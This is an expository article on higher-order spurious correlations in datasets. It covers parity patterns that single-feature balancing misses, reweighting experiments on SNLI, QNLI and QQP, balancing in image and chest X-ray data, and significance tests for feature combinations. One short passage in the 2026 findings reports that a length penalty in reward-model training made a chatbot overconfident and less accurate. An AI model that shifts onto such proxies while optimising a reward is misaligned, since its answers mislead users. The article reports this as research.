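# Higher-order spurious correlations: finding and removing feature combinations that predict labels in datasets

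## How features can predict a label together when none does alone

A higher-order spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a combination of two or more features that holds in a dataset but fails in the situations where people intend to use a model trained on it. In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new ones. An example might be a film review labeled "positive" or "negative", or a photograph labeled with the animal in it. A feature is a yes-or-no property of an example, such as whether a review contains the word "amazing" or whether a photograph has snow in it.

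A feature correlates with the label when knowing the feature changes how likely the label is. Some of these correlations are accidents of how people built the dataset. Well-known cases come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with the label "contradiction", an example that *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) repeats from earlier work. A model that has learned this correlation may score well on more SNLI data but make mistakes on other data, because mentioning a cat doesn't make one sentence contradict another.

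A common remedy is to balance the dataset by adding or dropping examples until every word appears equally often with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that pairs of words can still completely determine the label in a dataset balanced this way.

### Balance in symbols

Let each feature F take the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let y be a label from a set Y. A dataset has single-feature balance when, for every feature F, every value v and every label y,

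p(y | F = v) = 1/|Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels the right-hand side is 0.5.

A combination is two or more features considered together, and its order is the number of features in it. Any k features divide the dataset into at most 2ᵏ cells, a cell being the set of examples that share the same values on all k. The dataset has k-way balance when the labels are uniform in every one of these cells, whichever k features one picks:

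p(y | F₁ = v₁, …, Fₖ = vₖ) = 1/|Y|

When k = 1, this is single-feature balance. Balance at order k guarantees balance at every lower order, because a cell defined by fewer features is made up of several smaller cells, but it doesn't guarantee balance at higher orders. If the dataset has unequal numbers of each label, balance can instead mean that labels are independent of features, so that every cell has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses independence in this way for single features and notes in a footnote that features that are uninformative individually may still be informative in combination.

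In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which the labels are uniformly distributed given any single feature, and they argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" does appear more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones. They attribute this to how reviewers choose words, and a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or used metaphorically or sarcastically. On their view, a text's label must therefore depend on how its features interact, and every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Eisenstein disputes that all such correlations are spurious.

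The order of a combination depends on what we count as a feature. Gardner and colleagues call their notion of a simple feature "somewhat arbitrary". They mostly use single words, but for a parsing task they treat a verb and a preposition as one feature. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applies their uniformity requirement to bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) as well as to single words. This covers part of what is needed for two-way balance, but leaves out pairs of words that aren't adjacent.

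### Four short reviews

Schwartz and Stanovsky make their point with four training examples for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable (+) or unfavourable (−).

| Text | Contains "not" | Contains "good" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | no | yes | + |
| very bad | no | no | − |
| not good | yes | yes | − |
| not bad | yes | no | + |

Each of the four words occurs twice, once in a text labeled + and once in a text labeled −, so the set has single-feature balance. Two columns, one for "not" and one for "good", are enough to describe the texts, since a text without "not" has "very" and a text without "good" has "bad".

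Information theory can measure how much more two words reveal about the label than one. With two positive and two negative texts, the label carries one bit of information, the same as the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Knowing only that "good" is in the text leaves the odds even, so the word provides 0 bits about the label, as do "bad", "not" and "very". Knowing both words in the text determines the label, so the pair provides the full 1 bit.

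A model could reach perfect accuracy on these four texts by learning how "not" changes an adjective's meaning, or by memorising four pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky use two test texts to distinguish these strategies. The text "not very good" is unfavourable, but the memorising model predicts + because the text contains the adjacent pair "very good", which appeared only with + in training. The text "good" contains no pair, so the model has to guess.

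A model that has learned a rule over words, rather than a list of pairs, may still have learned the wrong rule. "Positive when exactly one of *not* and *good* is present" fits the four training texts and gets both test texts right. "Positive when exactly one of *very* and *bad* is present" fits the training texts equally well, because *very* appears in exactly the training texts that lack *not*, and *bad* in exactly those that lack *good*. But this second rule gets both test texts wrong, labelling "not very good" positive and "good" negative, and balancing single words does not favour the first rule over it.

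### Conjunctions and parities

How easily someone checking features one at a time can spot a combination depends on its logical form. A conjunction (logical AND) is present only when all its features are present. A parity is true when an odd number of its features are present; for two features, this is exclusive or (XOR). The four reviews follow a parity, since the label is + whenever exactly one of "not" and "good" appears in the text. A parity can also be the pattern a model is meant to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) makes XOR the intended task and adds a simpler spurious feature.

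Take 360 invented examples with two features, A and B, and 90 examples in each of the four cells. Half the labels are + and half −. In a dataset with a predictive conjunction, A and B together always go with +, and everything else leans towards − by two to one:

| Conjunction | + | − |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 0 |
| A only | 30 | 60 |
| B only | 30 | 60 |
| Neither | 30 | 60 |
| **All with A** | 120 | 60 |
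| **All without A** | 60 | 120 |

Anyone who counts labels for A alone will see that something is going on, since two thirds of the examples with A are positive against one third of those without it. The counts for B are the same. With a parity the lower rows go flat:

| Parity | + | − |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 90 |
| A only | 90 | 0 |
| B only | 90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 90 |
| **All with A** | 90 | 90 |
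| **All without A** | 90 | 90 |

A function is monotone if adding a feature never turns a positive label negative. *Exploiting Product Distributions to Identify Relevant Variables of Correlation Immune Functions* (Hellerstein, Rosell and colleagues, 2009) cites a general result that if the features are independent and each is present half the time, every feature that matters to a monotone function correlates with the label. A label defined by a conjunction is monotone, so the correlations in the conjunction example are not specific to its counts.

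A conjunction can still predict the label when neither of its features does alone, if the other cells cancel its effect. In the four reviews, "very" and "good" together always go with +, but neither word predicts the label by itself because "very bad" and "not good" cancel the surplus. With two features and four equally sized cells, exact cancelling always produces a parity pattern. A surplus of + where both features are present requires an equal shortfall in each cell with only one feature, which requires an equal surplus in the cell with neither.

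A little algebra shows the same thing. Score the label as 1 for + and −1 for −, and now code A and B as 1 when present and −1 when absent. The mean label in any cell is then

c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃AB

for some four numbers c₀ to c₃. The conjunction table has c₀ = 0 and the other three equal to 1/3. In the parity table c₃ is −1 and everything else is zero. Counting labels one feature at a time recovers c₁ and c₂ and never touches c₃, the term that belongs to the parity of A and B.

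The same pattern can occur at any order. The textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) proves that, for independent features that are each present half the time, fixing the values of any k features leaves the mean label unchanged exactly when every parity of one to k features has zero correlation with the label. If the label is a parity of k + 1 features, then no k features help predict it, but all k + 1 together determine it. For example, suppose that sarcasm flips the sentiment of a review just as "not" does. If all eight combinations of "not", "good" and a sarcastic tone are equally common, a review is equally likely to be positive or negative given any two of these features, but all three determine its label.

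Real datasets are only roughly balanced, and O'Donnell also gives a bound for that case. If no parity of up to k features correlates with the label by more than ε, then fixing k features shifts the mean label by at most 2ᵏε. For three features and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.08 on the scale from −1 to 1, or four percentage points in the share of positive labels. Because the bound doubles with each extra feature, small remaining correlations have little effect when k is small, but the bound guarantees less as k grows.

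Cryptographers worked out much of this first. Some ciphers merge several streams of bits into one with a fixed function, and an attacker can exploit any correlation between the output and a single input stream, or a pair or triple of them. O'Donnell recounts that in 1984 Siegenthaler named the absence of such correlations up to a given order "correlation immunity". This property helps protect a cipher, but in a dataset it hides a predictive combination of features from anyone who checks them one at a time.

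Standard learning methods have the same problem. A greedy decision tree picks one feature at a time by how well that feature separates the labels. Hellerstein and colleagues point out that when the label is a parity, every feature scores zero, including the relevant ones, so the scores can't guide the choice. Looking k features ahead doesn't help if the label is immune up to order k; the tree would have to look k + 1 ahead. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) proves a similar result for any procedure that ranks features by their individual association with the label and keeps the highest-ranked. As the individual associations of two features shrink towards zero, so does their priority, and the procedure discards them before considering them as a pair.

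All this depends on each feature being present in half the examples. Hellerstein and colleagues study skewing, a method that exploits this dependence. Skewing gives the training examples unequal weights, as if each feature had been present more or less than half the time, so that the features of a parity begin to correlate with the label. The method is sound when it has every possible combination of feature values, but it looks much weaker with random samples. Hellerstein and colleagues prove that a close variant of skewing needs a number of examples that grows faster than any power of n when the label is a parity of log n features hidden among n.

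Ordinary text is seldom evenly split, and Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show how much that matters. Each sentence has a plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't") verb phrase, followed by a favourable or unfavourable adjective. The label is the parity of the two choices, as in the four reviews. Suppose half of the opinions are favourable and writers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion. Negation alone then doesn't help predict the label, but the adjective does, because nine in ten sentences with a favourable adjective are positive. For neither to be informative alone, writers of both opinions must negate exactly half the time. Eisenstein concludes that full single-feature balance is vanishingly rare in richer grammars. If a curator forced that balance on the toy grammar, the verb phrase and the adjective together would still determine every label.

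## Why balancing single features can leave or create predictive pairs

A curator can move a dataset towards single-feature balance by weighting some training examples more than others, without adding or deleting any. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) did this for thousands of words at once in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. On three of their four datasets, single words became less predictive of the label, but pairs of adjacent words became more predictive.

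They reweighted existing examples partly because machine-written ones might introduce new artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) supports that concern. Three language models recreated part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair still reached 86 to 96% accuracy.

### The reweighting problem

Give each of the n training examples a weight qᵢ. Serrano and colleagues look for weights that meet three conditions:

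q₁ + … + qₙ = 1

qᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

q(y | Fⱼ = 1) = 1/|Y| for every word j and every label y

Here q(y | Fⱼ = 1) is label y's share of the total weight of the examples that contain word j. The last condition covers only examples that contain the word, so it is weaker than the single-feature balance defined earlier, which also covers examples without it. If the labels are balanced overall, the difference is small for a rare word, because the examples without it are nearly the whole dataset.

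A change of variables takes care of the first two conditions. Let zᵢ be any real number and set

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

This is the softmax function. It gives every example a positive weight and makes the weights add up to 1, so an optimiser can move the z values freely while it minimises the sum of squared differences between q(y | Fⱼ = 1) and 1/|Y|. In training, Serrano and colleagues multiply each example's loss (the penalty for predicting it badly) by n·qᵢ, which keeps the average multiplier at 1.

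There may be no weights that meet every condition exactly. To measure what is left over, they average the absolute differences across all d words and all labels:

Err(q) = (1 / (d·|Y|)) · Σⱼ Σ_y | q(y | Fⱼ = 1) − 1/|Y| |

With two labels, an error of 0.05 means that the examples containing a typical word split about 55 to 45.

### A pair that reweighting unbalances

Two features, a and b, can each predict the label even when the pair does not. Suppose that among examples with both features, 50 are positive and 50 negative. Among examples with only a, 80 are positive and 20 negative, and the same is true of examples with only b. Then 130 of the 200 examples with a are positive, as are 130 of the 200 examples with b.

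Now multiply the weight of each negative example by r once for every feature present. A negative example with one feature ends up with weight r, and a negative example with both ends up with r². For a to be balanced when present, the negative weight among examples with a has to equal the positive weight:

50r² + 20r = 130

The positive solution is r ≈ 1.42, and by symmetry it balances b as well.

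| Examples | Counts (+/−) | Weights after (+/−) | Negative share before | Negative share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | 50/50 | 50/101.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Only a | 80/20 | 80/28.5 | 20% | 26% |
| Only b | 80/20 | 80/28.5 | 20% | 26% |
| **All with a** | 130/70 | 130/130 | 35% | 50% |

The error over the two single features falls from 0.15 to 0, while the error for the pair rises from 0 to 0.17. Someone who checked only single features would see no remaining error and miss the increase for the pair.

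The pair ends up unbalanced because its negative examples are corrected for both a and b, although the pair had no surplus of positives. Multiplying once per feature balances a pair only when the pair's odds are the product of the odds for each feature alone. Here each feature alone has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of +, so the pair would have needed odds of 16 to 1. In that case, r = 4 would have balanced all three cells.

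Multiplying the weights of negatives with exactly one feature by 4, and leaving the other weights alone, would have balanced a and b and kept the pair at 50/50. But the three conditions don't favour this solution, since none of them involves a pair. An optimiser that starts from equal weights and follows the gradient is likely to end up nearer the bad solution. The gradient for zᵢ is qᵢ times a sum with one term for each listed feature in example i, so each feature present contributes separately to the change in the log of the weight. With these counts, following that gradient in small steps also leaves the pair about two thirds negative.

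### What happened to words and bigrams

Serrano and colleagues applied the procedure to four datasets, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and QQP. SNLI and MNLI are for natural language inference. In QNLI the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. As features, they used all words that appeared at least 100 times in the training data, in either of the two texts that make up an example. They dropped "recess" from SNLI, and "gobi" and "weakest" from QQP, because these words never occurred with one of the labels, which no weighting can fix.

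To see what happened to pairs, they drew 200 random bigrams from each dataset where the reweighting had worked.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Single-word error, before and after | Bigram error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | not measured |

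(These errors compare each word or bigram with the overall label mix rather than with exactly 1/|Y|.)

On MNLI, the procedure made single-word bias nearly four times worse. Serrano and colleagues point out that MNLI had very little of this bias to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that the optimiser works on squared differences while Err averages absolute ones, so reducing the first doesn't guarantee reducing the second.

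The bigram error rose on all three other datasets, but by very different amounts. On SNLI it doubled, although single words had improved by only 30%. On QQP it hardly moved, although single words had improved by about 70%. So the loss on pairs doesn't seem to be proportional to the gain on single words.

I trust the direction of these increases more than their size, except on QQP, where the reported rise is so small that its direction is doubtful too.

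The 200 sampled bigrams are a tiny fraction of the distinct bigrams in half a million sentence pairs, and the averages have no error bars. Because the sampling ignored frequency, many of these bigrams are probably rare, and the error for a rare bigram is very sensitive to unequal weights. For example, if a bigram occurs in three SNLI examples, one for each label, its error is zero under equal weights, and almost any other weights will raise it, even if they are unrelated to that bigram. Some of the increase may therefore be noise rather than new, systematic associations.

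Serrano and colleagues sampled only from bigrams that occur at least once with every label. This excludes the most predictive bigrams, those that occur with only one label, which reweighting can't balance. The sample also excludes pairs of words that aren't adjacent.

### Testing whether the models were still biased

A predictive word in the training data does no harm if the model ignores it. To test whether models ignore such words, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in the training data, ranked by z-score (a measure of statistical significance) and excluding stop words. They then sorted the test examples containing these words into a "usual-labels" set, where the example has the label that the word usually goes with, and an "unusual-labels" set, where it has any other label. For "nobody" in SNLI, the usual label is "contradiction", which accounts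 for 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing that word. An example that contains several of the words can be in both sets.

If a model has learned the usual labels, it should be more accurate on the usual-labels set than on the unusual-labels set. A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It shuffles which examples the model got right, keeping the set sizes and the total number of correct answers fixed. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the usual-labels set has at least as many correct answers as it actually had. For example, if each set has four examples and the model gets only the four usual ones right, just one of the 70 possible arrangements has that many correct answers in the usual set, so p is about 0.014. The p-values below can be so small because they come from an exact formula instead of random shuffles.

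The models were RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model pretrained on a large body of text, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, which were trained from scratch. The table shows the range over three training runs for RoBERTa and the result of one run for each LSTM.

| Model and dataset | p-value, equal weights | p-value, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
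| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM, SNLI | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| LSTM, QNLI | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| LSTM, QQP | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

The evidence of bias in RoBERTa weakened on every dataset. It disappeared on QNLI but remained strong on SNLI and QQP. Validation accuracy changed by only about a point.

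RoBERTa could have learned its associations in pretraining, but pretraining can't explain the bias in the LSTMs, because they and their word vectors were trained only on the reweighted data. On QQP, the p-value fell after reweighting, although the paper's text describes a rise for the LSTMs generally.

These p-values don't measure how large the bias is. When the test set is large, a small gap in accuracy produces a tiny p-value, so the change from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ can't be read as a percentage reduction in bias.

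### Are the bigrams to blame?

Serrano and colleagues suggest that models still learn the single-word bias through bigrams. If reweighting balances a word but leaves the bigrams containing it skewed, a model that learns those bigrams will still tend to give the word its usual label. This explanation fits the results, but they measured bigrams only in the data and didn't check whether the models' errors follow the bigrams whose balance got worse, which would be a more direct test.

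They also offer two explanations that don't involve pairs. One is lack of variety. Only 13 SNLI training examples contain "nobody" without being contradictions. To balance the word over three labels, those 13 would need twice the combined weight of the 2,368 contradictions, or roughly 364 times as much weight per example. A model would still see just 13 ways for "nobody" to occur with another label, however heavily each one counts. (The price of very unequal weights in effective sample size comes up again under the cost of balancing combinations.)

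Reweighting can also lower the quality of the data. SNLI's first sentences are based on photographs, which seldom show what someone's favourite thing is, so a second sentence containing "favorite" is usually neutral. Examples that contain the word but have another label may be strange or wrong, and reweighting makes them count for more.

Poor test examples could also produce a gap in accuracy without the model having learned anything about the words. On QNLI, the LSTM showed a gap after reweighting but RoBERTa showed no clear gap on the same test data, so bad labels are unlikely to fully explain the result. For SNLI and QQP, the three explanations remain open, and all three could easily be true.

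Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. This goes somewhat beyond their experiment, because they tried only one set of weights per dataset, chosen without regard to bigrams, and those weights seem to have worked for RoBERTa on QNLI.

### Balanced attributes in images

In image datasets, too, a pair of features can correlate with a label differently than each feature does alone. In imSitu, a dataset of photographed activities, the verb "unloading" and the location "indoors" each occur more often with men, but the two together occur more often with women. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) attribute this to what people are unloading, since men are often pictured with packages outdoors and women with laundry or dishes indoors.

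They also built a controlled example from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They split the digits into two arbitrary groups and whitened some corner pixels so that each of these pixels was white equally often in both groups. But when two particular pixels were both white, the image belonged to one group 80% of the time. In the trained network's predictions, this rose to 92%. Measures computed on one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

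Zhao and colleagues score how much a model trained on real photographs exaggerates the associations between gender and sets of attributes. Balancing single attributes by oversampling reduced this score only slightly, from 14.5 to 14.0 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and from 37.5 to 35.8 on imSitu. A different resampling method raised the score to 17.2 on COCO but lowered it to 16.2 on imSitu, so single-attribute methods don't always make the exaggeration worse.

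Balancing can also make two independent features correlated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that this can happen when the features influence the label, as the text of a review influences whether readers find it helpful. In an invented example, C is useful content, Z is an irrelevant quirk of style, and each of the four combinations has 100 reviews. Readers approve of 90 reviews with both, 50 with only C, 50 with only Z and 10 with neither. Reweighting the reviews so that Z alone no longer predicts approval lowers the share with C from 50% to 40% among reviews with Z and raises it to 60% among those without Z. But among reviews with C, approval is now 79% with Z and 70% without it, so Z still adds information for a model that also uses C.

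### Balancing hospitals in chest X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied a single unwanted factor, the hospital an X-ray came from. They used four public X-ray collections and nine labels, seven of them specific diseases. For each label, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, where the groups were patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

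Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases. Disease rates differ between hospitals (6.8% of images in one collection show pneumonia, and 1.3% in another), so a network trained on both can predict disease better on that data by recognising the hospital. This is easy to do, since a network could tell certain pairs of collections apart almost perfectly from an 8-by-8-pixel patch.

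To balance the data, Compton and colleagues dropped images, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but in 12 of those 45, training on one hospital alone was at least as good. In the 61 cases where adding the data hadn't hurt performance, balancing made it worse 26 times.

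Much of that damage probably comes from discarding images. When Compton and colleagues held the training set size fixed, the share of cases in which balancing hurt fell from 27% to 16%. To explain the rest, they cite a theoretical result from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that disease and hospital can be independent in the whole dataset but dependent once we know what is in the image.

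Suppose a mark appears on an X-ray whenever the patient has the disease, comes from hospital A, or both. There are two equally large hospitals, and half the patients at each have the disease, so the hospital alone doesn't predict the disease. An image without the mark always belongs to a healthy patient, while two thirds of the images with it come from patients with the disease. The mark therefore helps a model predict the disease, but it also partly reflects the hospital, so it will mislead the model wherever the link between the mark and the hospital changes. Schrouff and colleagues tested a version of this with coloured noise on handwritten digits. After balancing, the network classified 67% of test images correctly overall and essentially none in the worst group. Balancing worked well when the colour depended only on the unwanted factor, raising worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%.

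The X-ray evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from only one label out of nine. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). As the theory would predict, the hospital could also be identified least reliably from the internal representations of networks trained on that label, at 93% against 99%.

More recent work on X-rays suggests adjusting a network's scores instead when the unwanted factor is known. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so networks learn to diagnose the condition from the drain. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) rescaled such a network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups, without changing the network itself. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one) rose from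 0.23 to 0.73 on cases where the drain misleads, but fell from nearly 1 to 0.73 on cases where it helps. The method beat retraining the network's last layer on balanced data, but the test set was small and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

### Related findings from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the bigram measurement with current language models. The nearest parallel comes from training chatbots with a reward model, a network that scores responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward while training a small Llama model. Responses got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Here the pressure moved from one feature to another rather than from words to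 pairs. The change also appeared only after further training, whereas the worsened bigrams are visible in the reweighted data before training.

Reweighting on one attribute can also move errors between groups with little change in overall accuracy. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 medical datasets in which a minority group really had a higher rate of some condition, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting to make group and condition independent hardly changed overall accuracy. It narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority.

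Checking combinations of attributes can reveal differences that checking one attribute at a time misses. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reports that predictions of hospital deaths had a false-alarm rate of 28% for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". When the same patients were also divided by gender and insurance, the rates ranged from 21% to 37%. Each of those smaller groups had only 24 to 27 deaths, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

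In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where balancing the shortcut was the worst choice. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers is odd, a parity task, with the parity of the largest number as a shortcut. None of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned the real rule when the shortcut agreed with the label half the time, but 23 of 30 did when it agreed 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang suspect that once a model has mastered the examples that fit the shortcut, the few that don't fit dominate its further training. For one-layer models with a single head, the same increase in agreement reduced successes from 10 of 30 to none.

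## Counting combinations: significance tests and rule mining

Serrano and colleagues sampled 200 bigrams per dataset, which is enough to estimate how predictive pairs are on average, but finding which pairs predict the label requires counting labels for all of them. Because there are so many pairs and most are rare, many of the lopsided counts will be due to chance. Significance tests help separate bias from chance, and rule mining makes it possible to search through combinations without listing them all.

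### How biased collection shows up in the counts

Gardner and colleagues start from a simple model of how people bias a dataset. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source, in which a feature x is independent of a label y, which is 0 or 1. Whenever an example has the feature and the label 0, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. If x is the word "amazing" and 0 means an unfavourable review, unfavourable reviews containing "amazing" become too rare. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the result looks much like what annotators produce, not that annotators work this way.

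Suppose the person draws 200 examples with the feature, 100 with each label. All 100 positive examples survive, but only 100(1 − r) of the negative ones do, so

p(y = 1 | x = 1) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The share of positives is 0.5 with r = 0, 0.667 with r = 0.5, and 1 with r = 1. This share doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way reduces the random scatter around the biased share but not the bias itself. For n examples with the feature, the variance of the share is (1 − r)/(n(2 − r)²). (The paper prints the fraction with an extra square, which seems to be a mistake.) So as a dataset grows, more of its biased features become statistically detectable.

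To detect them, Gardner and colleagues use a standard z-test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of those examples that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for the three labels of SNLI. The z-value is the distance between p̂ and p₀ in standard deviations.

Gardner and colleagues computed z for all 28,000 words in SNLI. At a significance level of 0.01, a single test requires a z of about 2.3, but about 280 of 28,000 unbiased words would reach that by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 5.0 and keeps the chance of any false positives below 1%. To reach this threshold, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label in 57% of its occurrences,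 while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

A very large number of words passed, many more than earlier studies had pointed out. Those studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on p̂ when the labels are equally common. That ranking favours words like "nobody", which nearly always goes with "contradiction", over common words with a slight lean. In the z-test, "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a lean towards "neutral", and "there" had the strongest evidence of a lean towards "entailment". The z-values of such common words are probably a little too high, because Gardner and colleagues count a word twice when it occurs twice in the same example, although both occurrences share one label.

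Even weak associations between a word and a label affected a trained model. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may be different in whole sentences.

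### From words to pairs

The derivation also applies when x is a combination of words. Suppose annotators don't reject examples for containing word a or word b alone, but reject half of the negative examples that contain both. In the unbiased source, 5% of the examples with a also contain b.

Out of 2,000 draws with a, 100 also contain b. All 1,000 positives survive, including 50 with the pair. Of the 1,000 negatives, 50 contain the pair and the annotators discard 25 of these, so 975 are left. The pair now goes with the positive label in 50 of 75 examples, or 0.667, while a does so in 1,000 of 1,975, or 0.506. In general, if a share s of the examples with a also contain b, the bias of a alone is

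p(y = 1 | a) = 1/(2 − sr)

so a strong bias against a pair can look like a very weak bias against each of its words.

How many occurrences would it take to notice? Putting 1/(2 − r) into the formula for z with two labels gives, on average, z = √n · r/(2 − r). To reach a threshold z\*, a feature or pair therefore needs about

n = (z\* · (2 − r)/r)²

occurrences. (With exactly that many, it passes about half the time.) For r = 0.5 this is 9 times the square of the threshold. The threshold rises with the order of the combinations tested, because there are so many more of them:

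| Tested | Number of tests | Threshold z at 0.01 | Occurrences needed at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 28,000 | 5.0 | 220 |
| Pairs | 392 million | 6.6 | 390 |
| Triples | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 | 550 |

Testing pairs of words instead of single words multiplies the number of tests by 14,000 but less than doubles the number of occurrences needed for significance. The tails of the normal distribution fall off so fast that a slightly higher threshold makes up for the extra tests.

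Word a, with its share of 0.506, needs about 153,000 occurrences to pass the single-word test, which is more than a quarter of the examples in a dataset the size of SNLI. The pair needs 390 occurrences. It appears in 3.8% of the surviving examples with a, so about 10,200 of those examples would be enough. In this case, testing pairs takes a fifteenth of the data, even though the threshold is stricter.

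But few pairs occur 390 times. If an SNLI example has about 20 different words, it contains 190 pairs, and half a million examples contain about 95 million pairs in total. There are 392 million possible pairs, so most of them never occur.

Gardner and colleagues did test one set of pairs, in a task where a model predicts which word a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase attaches to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it attaches to the noun. They treated each verb-preposition pair as one feature and looked at the pairs that occurred at least ten times in the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences. Many were above or close to the significance threshold. Some of these correlations are legitimate, and a significance test can't distinguish them from spurious ones. For example, "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or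 idiosyncratic phrases.

Applying the same test to every pair of words would also produce many uninteresting results. Since "nobody" already predicts "contradiction" by itself, any common word paired with it will pass too. To find pairs that add something, the test has to replace p₀ with the label share expected from the two words' separate effects, for example by multiplying their odds. The z-value then measures the pair's own contribution, but estimating the expected share adds error when either word is rare.

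### Skipping combinations too rare to pass

Suppose a pair occurs in 20 SNLI examples and all 20 are contradictions. If the three labels were equally likely, this would happen with probability (1/3)²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But with 392 million tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 divided by 392 million, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the pair is not significant. No other labels for those 20 examples could have given a smaller p-value, so the test was unnecessary.

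The statistician Tarone realised that such hopeless tests needn't count towards the correction either. Llinares, Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2014), in *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features*, explain how this works for combinations of any order. They use Fisher's exact test, which asks how often a combination would go with a label at least as strongly as it does if the labels were dealt out at random. Take a dataset with N examples, of which n are positive (at most half), and a combination that is present in x of them, with x no larger than n. The smallest p-value it can reach is the one where all x examples are positive:

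Ψ(x) = C(n, x) / C(N, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x examples out of n. In a large dataset with equally common labels, Ψ(x) is roughly 1/2ˣ. A combination is testable if Ψ(x) is no larger than the corrected threshold.

That definition is circular, because the threshold depends on how many combinations are testable. The solution is to look for the lowest frequency σ at which

(number of combinations present in at least σ examples) × Ψ(σ) ≤ α

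where α is the significance level before correction. Here is an invented case with α = 0.05, equally common labels and 1,000 features, which have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations. Suppose 60,000 combinations occur at least 19 times. Then 60,000 × 1/2¹⁹ is 0.11, which is too much. If 40,000 occur at least 20 times, 40,000 × 1/2²⁰ is 0.038, which is small enough. So σ is 20, and one divides 0.05 by 40,000 instead of by 10³⁰¹.

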